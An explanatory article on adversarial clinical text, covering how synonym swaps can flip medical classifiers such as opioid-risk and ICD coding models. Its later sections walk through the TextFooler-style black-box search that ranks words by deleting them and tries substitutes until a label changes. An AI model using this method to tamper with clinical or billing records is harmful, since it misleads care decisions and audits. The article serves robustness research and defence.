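# Why adversarial clinical text can look normal to a reader yet mislead a medical classifier

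## What is adversarial clinical text?

Adversarial clinical text is medical writing that someone has deliberately altered so that a computer model labels it wrongly, although a human reader would still label it correctly. *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning* (Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues, *Science*, March 2019) illustrates this with two versions of a line from a patient's record. The first mentions "back pain" and "chronic alcohol abuse", and its label puts the patient's risk of opioid abuse at "High". The second replaces "back pain" with "lumbago" and "abuse" with "dependence" but is otherwise the same, and its label is "Low".

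Finlayson and colleagues describe the classifier in the lumbago example as hypothetical, and their figure shows how such an attack might go. This is easy to miss because the same page reports a real attack on a working image classifier. That classifier first labelled a photograph of a mole benign with more than 99% confidence, then labelled it malignant with 100% confidence after a change too small to see. For the text example, Finlayson and colleagues ran no experiment and cited another group's method for attacking general text classifiers. The lumbago example therefore shows what a misleading note could look like, but is not evidence of how often one would work.

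### What a clinical text classifier does

A clinical text classifier takes medical text and returns one or more labels from a fixed set. It first computes a score for each label, usually a probability, then applies a rule to turn the scores into a decision. Suppose the rule is to label a patient "high risk" whenever the score is at least 0.5. Notes that score 0.52 and 0.98 get the same label, but a small drop in score would change only the first note's label.

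Many medical tasks need more than one label per text. Tangudomkit, Chairat and Chaichulee (2026), in *Artificial intelligence for automated ICD-10 coding*, reviewed 24 studies of models that assign ICD-10 codes, the international diagnosis codes hospitals use for billing and statistics. One discharge summary may need several codes, so many of these models score each code separately and compare the score with a threshold.

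Hospitals have begun to use such models. Dai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating real-world deployment of an HL7-CDA-aligned LLM*, added coding models to the daily work of a medical centre in Taiwan, where a specialist takes 22 minutes on average to code one inpatient record by hand. In a 13-week trial, ten coding specialists worked with the models and a person still checked the codes before billing. The assisted workflows cut coding time and maintained accuracy.

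Medical classifiers also detect adverse drug events, which are harms caused by a medicine. Wu, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Developing a natural language processing system using transformer-based models*, trained classifiers to find these events in clinical notes. One of their methods gives the model only the words around a drug's name, and 15 words on either side worked best for the standard model they tested it on. At that length, a single changed word is about a thirtieth of the model's input.

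The third use has the least human checking. The US National Library of Medicine assigns subject headings to the medical papers in its PubMed database, and since 2024 a neural network has assigned them based on the title, abstract and a few publication details. According to the National Library of Medicine's *MTIX* (2024), the network replaced a system of dictionary terms, synonyms and hand-written rules, and human curators look at about a third of the articles it indexes. The network learned its associations from millions of earlier papers instead of using the older system's explicit list of which phrases stood for the same heading.

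### From spam filters to images

An adversarial input is one that somebody built to make a classifier err, unlike the ordinary inputs that every classifier sometimes gets wrong. Spammers were building such inputs long before they became a concern in medicine. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) describes spam filtering as a game between two players. One player sorts messages into spam and genuine mail. The other may turn a spam message $x$ into an altered message $x'$. Each change lowers the second player's payoff, and getting $x'$ past the filter raises it. The spammer can only edit so much, since an advertisement too garbled to sell the product is useless to them.

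One of their three scenarios was already a term swap, in which a simulated spammer could replace up to about 20 words per message with synonyms from WordNet, a lexical database. The target was a naive Bayes filter, which adds up the evidence from each word separately. In one setting, it missed 94 of 481 spam messages before any tampering and 408 afterwards. A filter redesigned to expect tampering missed 164. The simulated spammer knew the first filter's internal probabilities exactly, but a real one would have to guess them, so 408 is better read as a bad case than as a forecast.

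In *Exploiting Redundancy in Natural Language to Penetrate Bayesian Spam Filters*, Karlberger, Bayler and colleagues trained their own filter to guess which words other spam filters would flag. A program then replaced those words with more innocent synonyms, and the team ran 100 spam messages from May 2007 through three real filters. With synonym swaps alone, the number of messages that got through rose from 25 to 53 for DSPAM, from 25 to 31 for SpamAssassin and from 15 to 23 for Gmail. SpamAssassin also checks messages against lists of known spam links, which synonym swaps don't change, while DSPAM relied much more on the words.

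The name "adversarial examples" came later, from work on images. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, looked for the smallest change $r$ to an image $x$ that would make a classifier $f$ return some chosen wrong label $l$:

$$\text{minimise } \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x + r) = l,$$

with the altered pixel values kept inside the permitted range. They could solve this only approximately, but for every network they studied and every image they tried they found an altered copy that was hard to tell from the original and that the network got wrong. In one set of pictures, the network labelled every altered image an ostrich.

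### Why a word swap is never invisible

The image trick works because an image reaches the model as a very long list of numbers, and each number can move by a tiny amount. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave the arithmetic for the simplest kind of model, which multiplies each input number by a weight and adds up the results. Let the image have $n$ numbers, let the weights have average size $m$, and let the attacker move every number by $\epsilon$, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative. All the small effects then point the same way, and the total shifts by

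$$\epsilon \, m \, n.$$

With $\epsilon = 0.007$, $m = 0.01$ and $n = 100{,}000$ (the last two figures are invented), the shift is 7, which could easily be enough to change a label. Real image networks are more complicated than this, but a step of $\epsilon = 0.007$ changed the label that one of them gave to a photograph. That step is about as small as an ordinary 8-bit image file can record. The original and altered pictures can seem identical to the human eye, a point restated in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026).

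Text can't be changed in steps as small as a slight shift in a pixel's brightness. An attacker can't move a word a hundredth of the way from "abuse" to "dependence", only replace one with the other. The attacker also can't spread a faint change across the whole note, because each word is either changed or left as it was. In *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018) concluded that all changes to text are therefore perceptible, and added that replacing a single word can drastically alter a document's meaning. While a slightly brighter pixel doesn't stop an image from showing a mole, deleting "no" from "no evidence of malignancy" reverses the finding.

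Their own example shows that the edits are visible. In a film review, their program changed "terrible" to "horrific" or "horrifying", "considered" to "regarded" and "kids" to "youngsters". A sentiment classifier had labelled the original negative with 78.0% confidence, and it labelled the new version positive with 59.8%. The differences are obvious when the two versions are side by side. A careful reader might stumble even without the original, because the new version says "regarded slightly funny" instead of "regarded as slightly funny".

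An altered image can go unnoticed even next to the original, but an altered note goes unnoticed only when the reader doesn't have the original and the new word is one a clinician might well have written.

### The definition in symbols

If the change cannot be invisible, the definition has to say what it must be instead. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, answer with a list of conditions. Let $F$ be the classifier, $x$ the original text and $y$ its correct label, and suppose that the classifier gets the original right, so that $F(x) = y$. An altered text $x'$ is adversarial if

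$$F(x') \neq y \quad \text{and} \quad C_1(x, x'), \ldots, C_n(x, x') \text{ all hold,}$$

where each $C_i$ is a constraint that compares the altered text with the original. In the opioid example $x$ is the line with "back pain", $y$ is "high", and $F(x')$ is "low".

An attacker may accept any wrong label or want a particular one. If the only labels are "high" and "low", these goals are the same because there is only one wrong label. In billing, the goals differ. The discharge summaries that Dai and colleagues collected from one hospital contained 11,991 different codes, and an attacker who wants a better-paid code would gain little from a random wrong one.

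The constraints fall into four groups: meaning, grammar, overlap and absence of suspicion. We can show how an edit breaks each one using the invented sentence "The patient denies chest pain."

| Constraint | What it requires of the altered text | An edit that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning | It says the same thing as the original | "The patient reports chest pain" |
| Grammar | It contains no new grammatical errors | "The patient deny chest pain" |
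| Overlap | It shares most of its characters with the original | "The p@t13nt d3n!es ch3st p@1n" |
| No suspicion | It looks as though nobody has tampered with it | "The patient gainsays chest pain" |

Overlap is less suitable than the other constraints for clinical terms because it compares characters, which are a poor guide to medical meaning. Two small edits change "hypertension" to "hypotension", turning high blood pressure into low. A strict edit limit would allow that change but forbid replacing "back pain" with "lumbago", which means nearly the same thing but shares few letters with it. Overlap limits make more sense for attacks that use misspellings, since the reader must be able to recover the original word.

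An attacker does not always need all four. Morris and colleagues point out that suspicion depends on the setting. In their examples, a sentence that would pass in a small child's homework might look odd in an academic paper, and people who knowingly download a pirated document do not care that someone has altered it. Similarly, in medicine, if a note goes straight from a hospital's computer to an insurer's without anyone reading it, an odd phrase does the attacker no harm until someone audits the file.

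The meaning constraint is meant to keep the label $y$ correct after the note is altered. It usually does, but Morris and colleagues give an exception. Changing "why" to "wherefore" preserves a passage's meaning but changes the correct label if the task is to tell modern English from Shakespeare's. A medical counterpart would be a classifier that separates leaflets for patients from letters between doctors. Replacing "heart attack" with "myocardial infarction" keeps the meaning but might change the correct label.

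Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, call an altered text *valid* if people give it the same label as the original, and *natural* if people think a human wrote it. They argue that an attack on any system with human readers needs text that is both valid and natural. An invalid text no longer conveys the attacker's intended message, and an unnatural one exposes the attacker.

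Validity is a weaker requirement than sameness of meaning. If "left knee pain" becomes "right knee pain", the note becomes false in a way that would matter greatly to a surgeon, but the patient's risk of opioid abuse is presumably unchanged. Validity also assumes that there is a correct label to preserve, which can be doubtful in medicine. Finlayson and colleagues observe that in many cases no single person can say definitively whether a mole in a photograph is benign or cancerous. They worry that attackers would choose those borderline cases, where a reviewer would struggle to show that the new answer was wrong.

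### Three senses of "readable"

People often call adversarial text "readable", which can mean that a reader understands it, that it looks unaltered, or that it keeps the original meaning. A text can have some of these properties without the others. "The patient has hypotension" is clear and looks unaltered, but it changes the meaning if the original said "hypertension". "The patient gainsays chest pain" is understandable and keeps the original meaning, but it looks wrong. A line of genuine hospital abbreviations may be unaltered and accurate but incomprehensible to a reader from outside the ward.

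Dyrmishi and colleagues measured these properties separately in a survey about film and service reviews. Participants first saw each text alone. They rated how clear its meaning was, said whether a human had written it or a computer had altered it, and picked out the words they suspected had been altered. Later they saw altered texts together with the originals and judged whether the meaning had survived. The order matters because a person who has only the altered text can judge whether it is clear and whether it looks odd, but not whether it keeps the original meaning.

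*Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing* (2018) notes that a person's ability to classify an altered text correctly does not indicate how perceptible the changes are. For example, someone can recognise that a film review is negative and still be sure that a machine has altered it.

The opioid example fits the first two senses, at least for a clinical reader. "Lumbago" is an established term for lower back pain, and nothing about "chronic alcohol dependence" suggests tampering, although Finlayson and colleagues don't report testing this on readers. The example fits the third sense less clearly. If "dependence" and "abuse" are different clinical findings, the correct risk label may have changed with the word, and a classifier that returned a new label would not necessarily be wrong.

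## Why can a synonym change a classifier's answer?

A clinician understands "lumbago" and "back pain" to mean nearly the same thing, but a classifier first converts them into different numbers. Unless the model's design or training leads it to treat the two terms similarly, that difference can change the label it assigns.

### From a note to a label

Before a classifier runs, software called a tokeniser cuts the note into tokens, the words or pieces of words that the model processes as single units. After this step, "back pain" and "lumbago" have no token in common. "Back pain" becomes two everyday words, whereas a tokeniser built for general English may cut the rarer "lumbago" into fragments.

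Most modern models then look up each token's embedding, a list of numbers learned in training (768 of them in the standard version of BERT, a widely used language model). Training can give the tokens in "back pain" and "lumbago" similar embeddings, but nothing guarantees it.

The model next turns its numbers into a score. The simplest kind of classifier, logistic regression, makes this easy to follow because it can do without embeddings. Each term $t$ has a fixed weight $w_t$, and the score $s$ is the sum of the weights of the terms in the note plus a constant $b$, called the bias. A standard formula then turns the score into a probability $p$:

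$$s = b + \sum_{t} w_t, \qquad p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-s}}.$$

Suppose an opioid-risk classifier labels a patient "high" when the probability is at least 0.5, which corresponds to a score of 0 or more. In this invented example, the classifier has a bias of −1.0 and weights of +0.8 for "back pain", +1.5 for "alcohol abuse", +0.1 for "lumbago" and +0.3 for "alcohol dependence".

| Note | Score | Probability | Label |
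|---|---|---|---|
| "back pain", "alcohol abuse" | 1.3 | 0.786 | High |
| "lumbago", "alcohol abuse" | 0.6 | 0.646 | High |
| "back pain", "alcohol dependence" | 0.1 | 0.525 | High |
| "lumbago", "alcohol dependence" | −0.6 | 0.354 | Low |
| A longer note with both original terms and other signs of risk | 4.0 | 0.982 | High |
| The longer note after both swaps | 2.1 | 0.891 | High |

Neither swap alone changes the short note's label, but together they lower its score by 1.9 points, and it was only 1.3 points above the threshold. The longer note's score falls by the same 1.9 points, but its label stays "high" because it started further above the threshold. Its label would change too if the hospital flagged only patients above 0.9.

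*Publicly available machine learning models for identifying opioid misuse* compared several classifiers on the hospital notes of 1,000 patients. One logistic regression used the 71,987 words found in the notes. Another used 15,651 concept codes from the Unified Medical Language System (UMLS), a US National Library of Medicine resource that groups different names for the same medical concept. Swapping two names that share a code doesn't change the second classifier's input, so its answer stays the same. Swapping terms can still change the answer if the software that assigns the codes misses one of them, or if they have separate codes, as a general term and a narrower one may.

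The version that used concept codes detected 71% of the misuse cases and the version that used words detected 62%, though the margins of error overlap widely. A neural network that used words detected 75%. A developer who looks only at accuracy would therefore have little reason to prefer concept codes, even though they offer some protection against synonym swaps.

### What a transformer changes

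BERT and today's large language models are transformers, which pass a text's embeddings through a stack of layers before computing a score. In each layer, an operation called attention updates every token's numbers by mixing in numbers from the other tokens. By the last layer, "lumbago" has different numbers in a note about a slipped disc and repeat oxycodone prescriptions than in a note about a gardening injury, so its effect on the score depends on the rest of the note.

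Swapping in a synonym may have little effect if the surrounding words supply the meaning that a rare term lacks. But the swap also changes the information that neighbouring tokens receive, so its effect can be larger than the term's own contribution. Measuring the effect requires running the altered note through the classifier, because a list of weights like the one in the table above doesn't show it.

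In one medical test, replacing names with synonyms or related terms hurt a model that uses context about as much as one that doesn't. Araujo, Carvallo and colleagues (2021), in *Stress Test Evaluation of Biomedical Word Embeddings*, tested models that mark disease and chemical names in PubMed abstracts. They replaced those names with synonyms or related terms from UMLS wherever they found one. On one set of disease names, both models lost a little over half their F1 score, which combines the share of marked names that are right with the share of true names found (1 is perfect). BioBERT, a transformer trained on medical papers, fell from 0.863 to 0.366, and a model that gives each word one fixed embedding, whatever the context, fell from 0.788 to 0.351.

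These figures overstate the effect of a pure synonym swap. One replacement changed "arrhythmia" to "heart conduction disorder", which is longer and differs slightly in meaning. Marking names in a text is also a different task from labelling a whole note, where one unfamiliar term can matter less.

Researchers have proposed several reasons why training might lead a model to represent two names for one concept so differently. Experiments on medical text support two of them fairly well. One is that one of the names appeared too rarely in the training data, and the other is that embeddings reflect how words are used rather than how they are defined. Some medical evidence also supports shortcuts, which are wordings that go with a label in the training data without causing it. The evidence is mostly against the splitting of words into pieces as a major cause, and the argument about patterns that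 people don't perceive comes from work on images.

### Names that were rare in training

A model can't learn much about a term that rarely appears in its training data. *Counting Clues* (2025) shows this with a method that answers medical questions by counting how often the terms in a question occur with each possible answer in a large body of text. In one question, the right answer was "hypertensive emergency" and a clue was "throbbing headache". The two never occurred together in the text, so the clue added nothing. When the counts also included "pounding headache" and two other synonyms, the right answer rose from fourth place to first. Neural networks don't rely on exact counts and can apply some of what they learn about one term to similar terms, so a rare synonym should be less of a problem for them.

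Araujo and colleagues' retraining experiment is better evidence. When they added synonym-swapped examples to the training data, BioBERT's score on the swapped disease names rose from 0.366 to 0.819, close to the retrained model's 0.840 on the original text. The model could evidently handle these names but had lacked examples of them. The experiment doesn't show that rarity alone caused the low score, since the new examples also taught the model where the longer replacement names begin and end.

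Clinical models lose accuracy even when only one word changes. In *Deep learning models are not robust against noise in clinical text*, Moradi, Blagec and Samwald (2021) replaced one word per sample with a near-synonym in four clinical tasks, such as deciding whether one sentence from a patient's record follows from another. They checked the altered samples by hand, corrected labels that no longer fitted and discarded text that no longer made sense. Scores fell on all four tasks. However, they compared scores on only 200 altered samples per task with scores on the full test set, so some of the drop may come from which samples they kept. Some of the synonyms were also loose, as when "tolerate procedure" became "tolerate therapy".

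Training on text that resembles the attacks also helps outside medicine. In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) found that it prevented many attacks on BERT. They also judged that 96% to 99% of the attacks they analysed had changed the text's meaning, and attributed the attacks' success more to the poor quality of the altered text than to the model.

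### Words in pieces

Tokenisers often cut medical words in odd places. A common type starts from single letters and repeatedly joins the pair of neighbouring pieces that occurs most often in a large body of text, so frequent words end up whole and rare ones stay in fragments. *Specialised or Generic?* (Warr, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows a general tokeniser cutting "consolidation" into "cons-olid-ation", while one built from radiology reports keeps it whole. On the study's reports, the general tokeniser averaged 2.7 tokens per word.

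The most direct test found little evidence that splitting medical words at poor points causes errors on rare terms. Jiménez Gutiérrez, Sun and Su (2023), in *Biomedical Language Models are Robust to Sub-optimal Tokenization*, built a tokeniser that splits medical words at more meaningful points, such as "nephr" for kidney and "ectomy" for surgical removal. They trained one model with it and another with the tokeniser of PubMedBERT, a version of BERT trained on PubMed papers. The two models did almost equally well at finding disease, drug and gene names and at matching names to concepts.

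PubMedBERT's handling of "neuromodulation" shows why the bad cuts did so little harm. Its tokeniser splits the word into "neuromod" and "ulation". When the embeddings of those pieces are averaged, the nearest words include "immunomodulation", which ends in the same fragment but concerns the immune system. By the model's final layer, the intermediate layers have largely repaired the damage, and "neuroexcitation" and "neuroregulation" have replaced "immunomodulation" among the nearest words.

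Warr and colleagues did find that a general tokeniser worsened results in models that write the conclusion of a radiology report. Without earlier training on medical papers, a model with the general tokeniser scored 0.399 for getting the diseases right in chest X-ray reports, against 0.514 with the radiology tokeniser. Earlier training on PubMed abstracts closed the gap for CT reports but left most of it for X-rays. Their general tokeniser was much worse suited to medicine than either of the two that Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues compared, which may explain the different results. Neither team tested synonym swaps, so splitting a word badly could still contribute to a particular error, especially in a small model with little medical training.

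### Embeddings learned from usage

BERT and its medical variants learn to predict hidden words from the surrounding text. Terms that occur in similar contexts therefore get similar embeddings, whether or not they mean the same thing. "Lumbago" and "back pain" could get dissimilar embeddings simply because different kinds of authors use them, while opposites such as "mild" and "severe" can get similar ones because they fit many of the same contexts.

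Researchers often measure how close two embeddings are by cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. *Evaluating Open-Weight Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction* (2025) reports a similarity between "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" of 0.59 and 0.64 in two general models and 0.88 in a medical one. For "liver metastases" and "metastatic lesion in liver", however, the medical model's similarity was lower, at 0.79 compared with 0.86 and 0.88 in the general models. According to the same paper, "evidence of tumour" and "no evidence of tumour" can also have highly similar embeddings.

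Chen, Ji and Evans (2022), in *Balanced Adversarial Training*, measured two kinds of mistake in general English, using a BERT model that decided whether one sentence followed from another. Synonym attacks, which should not have affected the answers, changed about 37% of the correct ones. When an attack replaced a word with its opposite, which should usually have changed the answer, the model kept its old answer about 57% of the time.

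*Self-Alignment Pretraining for Biomedical Entity Representations* (Liu, Shareghi and colleagues, 2020) measured how often PubMedBERT embeddings match a medical name to the right concept. For each name found in a text, the researchers looked for the name in a medical vocabulary with the nearest embedding. That nearest name belonged to the right concept 77.8% of the time for disease names from one set of PubMed abstracts, and 42.5% of the time for one set of phrases from social media.

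Liu and colleagues then trained the model further on 11.8 million pairs of names that UMLS lists under the same concept, producing SapBERT. The training pulled names of the same concept together and pushed those of different concepts apart, concentrating on the cases the model separated worst. SapBERT scored 92.0% and 70.5% on the same two tests. Names with similar spellings, such as "hydroxychlorochin" and "hydroxychloroquine", had been easy to match from the start, but the drug's brand name, "Plaquenil", and its abbreviation, "HCQ", were hard. "Lumbago" and "back pain" resemble the hard cases because their spellings don't indicate that they name the same concept.

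*UmlsBERT* (2020) compared four models on just six words. Only the model trained with UMLS placed "kidney" near "ren", "mass" near "lump" and "feet" near "pedal".

The lack of definitions may not explain all of the gap that SapBERT closed. Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues trained their own copy of PubMedBERT using only the fill-in-the-blank exercise, one of the two in the original training. Without synonym training, their copy scored 88.5% on the same disease names, three quarters of the way from PubMedBERT's score to SapBERT's. On a broader set of medical concepts, it scored only one point higher than PubMedBERT (44.9% compared with 43.9%), but SapBERT also reached only 50.8%.

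Tests with reworded diagnosis codes support the same conclusion. Excoffier, Roehr and colleagues (2024), in *Generalist embedding models are better at short-context clinical semantic search*, took the official descriptions of 100 codes from ICD-10-CM, the US version of ICD-10, and had ChatGPT reword each one ten times. A model passed if it placed the rewording closer to the original than to any other official description. The best general model passed 84.0% of the time, the best clinical model (ClinicalBERT) 64.4% and PubMedBERT 48.9%. The three best general models all matched "heart deterioration" to "heart failure" and the three best clinical ones all missed it, while the reverse happened with "heart collapse".

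Medical training probably didn't hold the clinical models back. PubMedBERT passed 78.1% of the time with extra training on matching general search queries to texts, and 48.9% without it. The rewordings are also imperfect examples of clinical synonyms. Many only reorder the words, as in "shoulder and upper arm traumatic amputation", and few clinicians would write "heart deterioration".

Later work finds that training reduces the distance between synonyms but does not eliminate it. *DR.EHR* (2025) tested searches of patients' records. A general model scored 86.75 out of 100 when the record contained the exact search term and 71.57 when it contained only a synonym. Training that included synonyms raised the scores to 97.66 and 84.07, but narrowed the gap between them only from about 15 points to about 14.

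Rey-Blanco and Cruz (2026), in *Small data but Specific*, add that a coding model must bring true synonyms together while keeping closely related conditions apart. For example, infections with *Brucella suis* and *Brucella melitensis* are closely related but have different codes. The researchers trained their system on deliberately confusing alternatives like these, and it chose the right code for 70.9% of diagnoses and other short phrases from Spanish case reports. The best public model they tested was right for about 22%. Part of that difference is due to language, since their system was trained on Spanish medical text and the public models mainly on English.

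All these studies measure distances between names, and a distance need not change a label. Suppose a classifier multiplies the embedding of a term by a list of weights $w$ to get the term's contribution to the score. Replacing "back pain" with "lumbago" then changes the score by

$$\Delta s = w \cdot (e_{\text{lumbago}} - e_{\text{back pain}}),$$

where $e$ is the embedding of each term. If the difference between the embeddings is at right angles to $w$, the score doesn't move, however far apart the terms are. If the difference lies along $w$, a small gap can be enough. The weights in turn depend on which differences went with which labels in the training data.

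### Shortcuts

Suppose a hospital's pain clinic treats most of its high-risk patients and usually writes "back pain", while its orthopaedic clinic usually writes "lumbago". The choice of term would then help predict opioid risk in that hospital's records, even though it doesn't cause the risk. A classifier that learned this shortcut would do well on more notes from the same hospital but badly on a note in which someone had swapped the terms.

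Such a pattern in the data is not yet a shortcut in the model. *UNMASK* (2026) keeps the two apart. An attribute $a$, such as the presence of a word, is linked to a label $y$ in the training data if

$$P(Y = y \mid A = a) \neq P(Y = y),$$

which means that the label is more or less common among texts with the attribute than among texts in general. A trained model may rely on only some of the attributes that meet this condition. To show that it relies on a particular one, a researcher has to change that attribute and see whether the prediction moves.

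Models pick up such patterns in general text. *Less Learn Shortcut* (2022) found that words linked to a label in the training data contributed much more to predictions than random words did. Chew, Lin and colleagues (2023) found in *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis* that these links also move unrelated words closer together in the embedding space. Training on labels can therefore distort word distances that earlier training had got right.

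*Bridging Explainability and Embeddings* (Păduraru, Barbalau and colleagues, 2024) looks for shortcuts in a classifier that decides whether notes from chest examinations report an abnormal finding. Its method starts a classifier's weights at the embedding of each label's name, trains the classifier, and then checks which unrelated phrases the weights have moved towards. The shortcuts it found led to false negatives, or missed findings, which the paper calls dangerous. This is direct evidence of shortcuts in medical text, but the method looks for phrases unrelated to the label, not for pairs of synonyms. *Robust Biomedical Publication Type and Study Design Classification with Knowledge-Guided Perturbations* (Ming, Menke and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar case, in which topic words outweighed "randomized" in a classifier that labels medical papers by study design.

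Irrelevant wording can change a large share of a model's answers. In *Trajectory-Guided Steering*, Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026) asked a small language model (8 billion parameters) whether hospital discharge summaries showed each of 16 diseases. They asked about every summary twice, changing one gender word in the prompt and leaving the summary unchanged. Gender has no bearing on the diagnosis of any of the 16 diseases, yet the answer changed in 9.7% to 53.5% of cases, depending on the disease. The rate was highest for hypertension, and for diabetes it was 35.1%. A shortcut is the likely but unproven explanation, because the researchers didn't trace the effect to a pattern in the training data. The swapped gender words also aren't synonyms, so these rates are weak evidence of how often a synonym such as "lumbago" would change an answer.

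### Patterns that people don't perceive

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that image classifiers react to tiny changes because those changes alter patterns that predict the label but that people don't perceive. A model that reacts this way may be making good use of its data.

They write a classifier as a weighted sum plus a bias, as in the opioid example, but with general features $f$ in place of terms. A feature is any number computed from the input $x$. With the two labels written as $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label:

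$$\mathbb{E}[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] \geq \rho > 0.$$

It is robust if it still tends to agree after an attacker has made the worst change $\delta$ from a permitted set $\Delta(x)$:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y \cdot f(x + \delta)\Big] \geq \gamma > 0.$$

Ordinary training rewards a model for using any useful feature, robust or not.

In one experiment, researchers altered each training image slightly so that a standard network misclassified it, for example as a cat instead of a dog, and then labelled the image with the wrong class. A person would see a dog labelled "cat". A new network trained only on these images still classified unaltered pictures with good accuracy. When the new classes were chosen at random, the alterations were almost the only connection between the images and their labels, so the alterations must have carried information about real cats.

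The idea carries over to text if $\Delta(x)$ is the set of permitted synonym swaps. The presence of the words "back pain" is then a useful feature if they are more common in high-risk notes, but it isn't robust, because a swap removes it. The likeness to images is only partial, because a reader can see the words "back pain" and just doesn't notice that choosing them over "lumbago" matters to the model. Ilyas and colleagues experimented only on images, so applying their argument to clinical notes is an inference.

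Useful features also don't explain every adversarial image. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that another researcher, Nakkiran, built adversarial images that don't exploit them. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs" and attributes them to blind spots in one set of model weights. If the lumbago swap exploited a bug, retraining the classifier from a different random start might remove the problem. If it exploited a useful feature, other classifiers trained on similar notes would probably share the weakness. Ilyas and colleagues use the same reasoning to explain why one altered image often fools several networks.

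*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) disputes how useful the hidden patterns are. It extracted the patterns from networks trained on labelled images and found they were of little use to networks trained in other ways, such as by filling in missing parts of a picture.

Other critics question whether people are unable to perceive these patterns. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) cites an experiment in which people guessed, well above chance, which label a computer had given to most of the adversarial images they saw. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) further divides the fragile patterns into those entangled with patterns people would find meaningful and those that are accidents of how the dataset was assembled. The two clinics' different habits of writing "back pain" and "lumbago" would produce a pattern of the second kind, which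 would stop predicting anything once the notes came from another hospital.

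## How are misleading swaps found, and how often do they work?

An attacker who can't see a classifier's weights can still work out which words it relies on by altering the note, resubmitting it and checking how the predicted probability changes. Programs that look for misleading swaps automate this trial and error and return the swaps that changed the model's answer, called searched swaps. Other tests swap terms at random or by a fixed rule, without using the model's output to choose them, so their results can't be compared directly with those of a search.

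### The search, step by step

*Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) introduced TextFooler, a search program that needs only the labels and probabilities the classifier returns. Later attacks on medical text follow the same outline.

TextFooler starts by deleting each word in turn and recording how far the probability of the correct label falls. If $P(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives to the correct label $y$ for the text $x$, the importance of a word $w$ is

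$$I_w = P(y \mid x) - P(y \mid x \text{ without } w).$$

The program then takes the most important word and lists possible replacements. It discards any that are a different part of speech or that change the sentence too much, as measured by a separate model that compares embeddings of the two sentences. It runs the classifier on the text with each remaining candidate. If any candidates change the label, the search stops and returns whichever of them leaves the text most similar to the original. Otherwise the program keeps the replacement that lowered the probability most and moves on to the next word.

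Here is the same search on the short note from the invented opioid-risk example, with a threshold of 0.5 and each clinical term treated as one unit.

| Text submitted to the classifier | Probability of "high" | What the program does |
|---|---|---|
| The original note | 0.786 | Starts the ranking |
| "Alcohol abuse" deleted | 0.450 | Ranks this term first (a fall of 0.336) |
| "Back pain" deleted | 0.622 | Ranks this term second (a fall of 0.164) |
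| "Alcohol abuse" changed to "alcohol dependence" | 0.525 | Keeps the swap and continues |
| "Back pain" also changed to "lumbago" | 0.354 | Stops, because the label is now "low" |

Deleting "alcohol abuse" alone would have changed the label, but swapping it for "alcohol dependence" does not, because the new term still adds a little to the score. The ranking therefore shows which terms matter to the model but not which have a useful replacement. Some important terms have none. *Improving Postpolypectomy Surveillance Decisions Using an Automated Analysis* tested a model that reads colonoscopy reports on typing errors but not on synonym swaps, on the grounds that such swaps are rare in practice. It gives the example of "adenoma", which has no exact variant.

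The search is also greedy, so it takes the best step available each time and doesn't go back. If two swaps work only in combination, and neither looks promising alone, the program may miss them. A failed search therefore doesn't prove that no misleading version exists.

Searching for misleading swaps takes many queries to the classifier. Ranking the words alone takes one query per word, a number that *Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms* (2025) aims to reduce. Against BERT, TextFooler averaged 166 queries for film reviews of about 20 words and 4,403 for news articles of about 885 words. Hospital discharge summaries can be much longer, so an attacker might have to submit versions of one summary thousands of times.

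Finding misleading swaps is harder for an attacker who sees only labels. In the example, the label is still "high" after the first swap, so this attacker would not see that the probability had dropped from 0.786 to 0.525. One way around this is to train a substitute model and search for swaps on that, much as Karlberger and colleagues did with spam filters.

With full access to the probabilities, the search worked very well on general text. On film reviews averaging 215 words, TextFooler cut BERT's accuracy from 90.9% to 13.6% while changing 6.1% of the words. The attack success rate is the share of initially correct predictions that become wrong:

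$$\frac{90.9 - 13.6}{90.9} \approx 85\%.$$

Short texts needed heavier editing. On the 20-word reviews, TextFooler changed 16.7% of the words and reduced BERT's accuracy to 11.5%. These figures count every altered text that passed the program's own checks, but such checks sometimes miss changes in meaning.

### Where the replacement words come from

The oldest of the common sources is WordNet, the lexical database that Dalvi and colleagues used in their simulated attack on spam filters. It is still in use. The program in *Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms* tries a word's WordNet synonyms from most to least similar until the classifier errs or the list runs out. *A Grey-box Text Attack Framework using Explainable AI* (2025) also takes synonyms from WordNet, changing one word, then more, until the label flips. WordNet covers everyday English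 well, but it wasn't built to list all the names of a disease or a drug.

TextFooler uses word embeddings instead. For each word, it takes up to 50 neighbours with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Ordinary embeddings would put many opposites on that list, so Jin and colleagues chose a set that other researchers had adjusted to bring out synonyms. But the list doesn't depend on the sentence, so a word with two meanings can get a synonym for the wrong one. Garg and Ramakrishnan (2020), in *BAE*, give the example of "The restaurant service was poor", where "poor" might become "broke".

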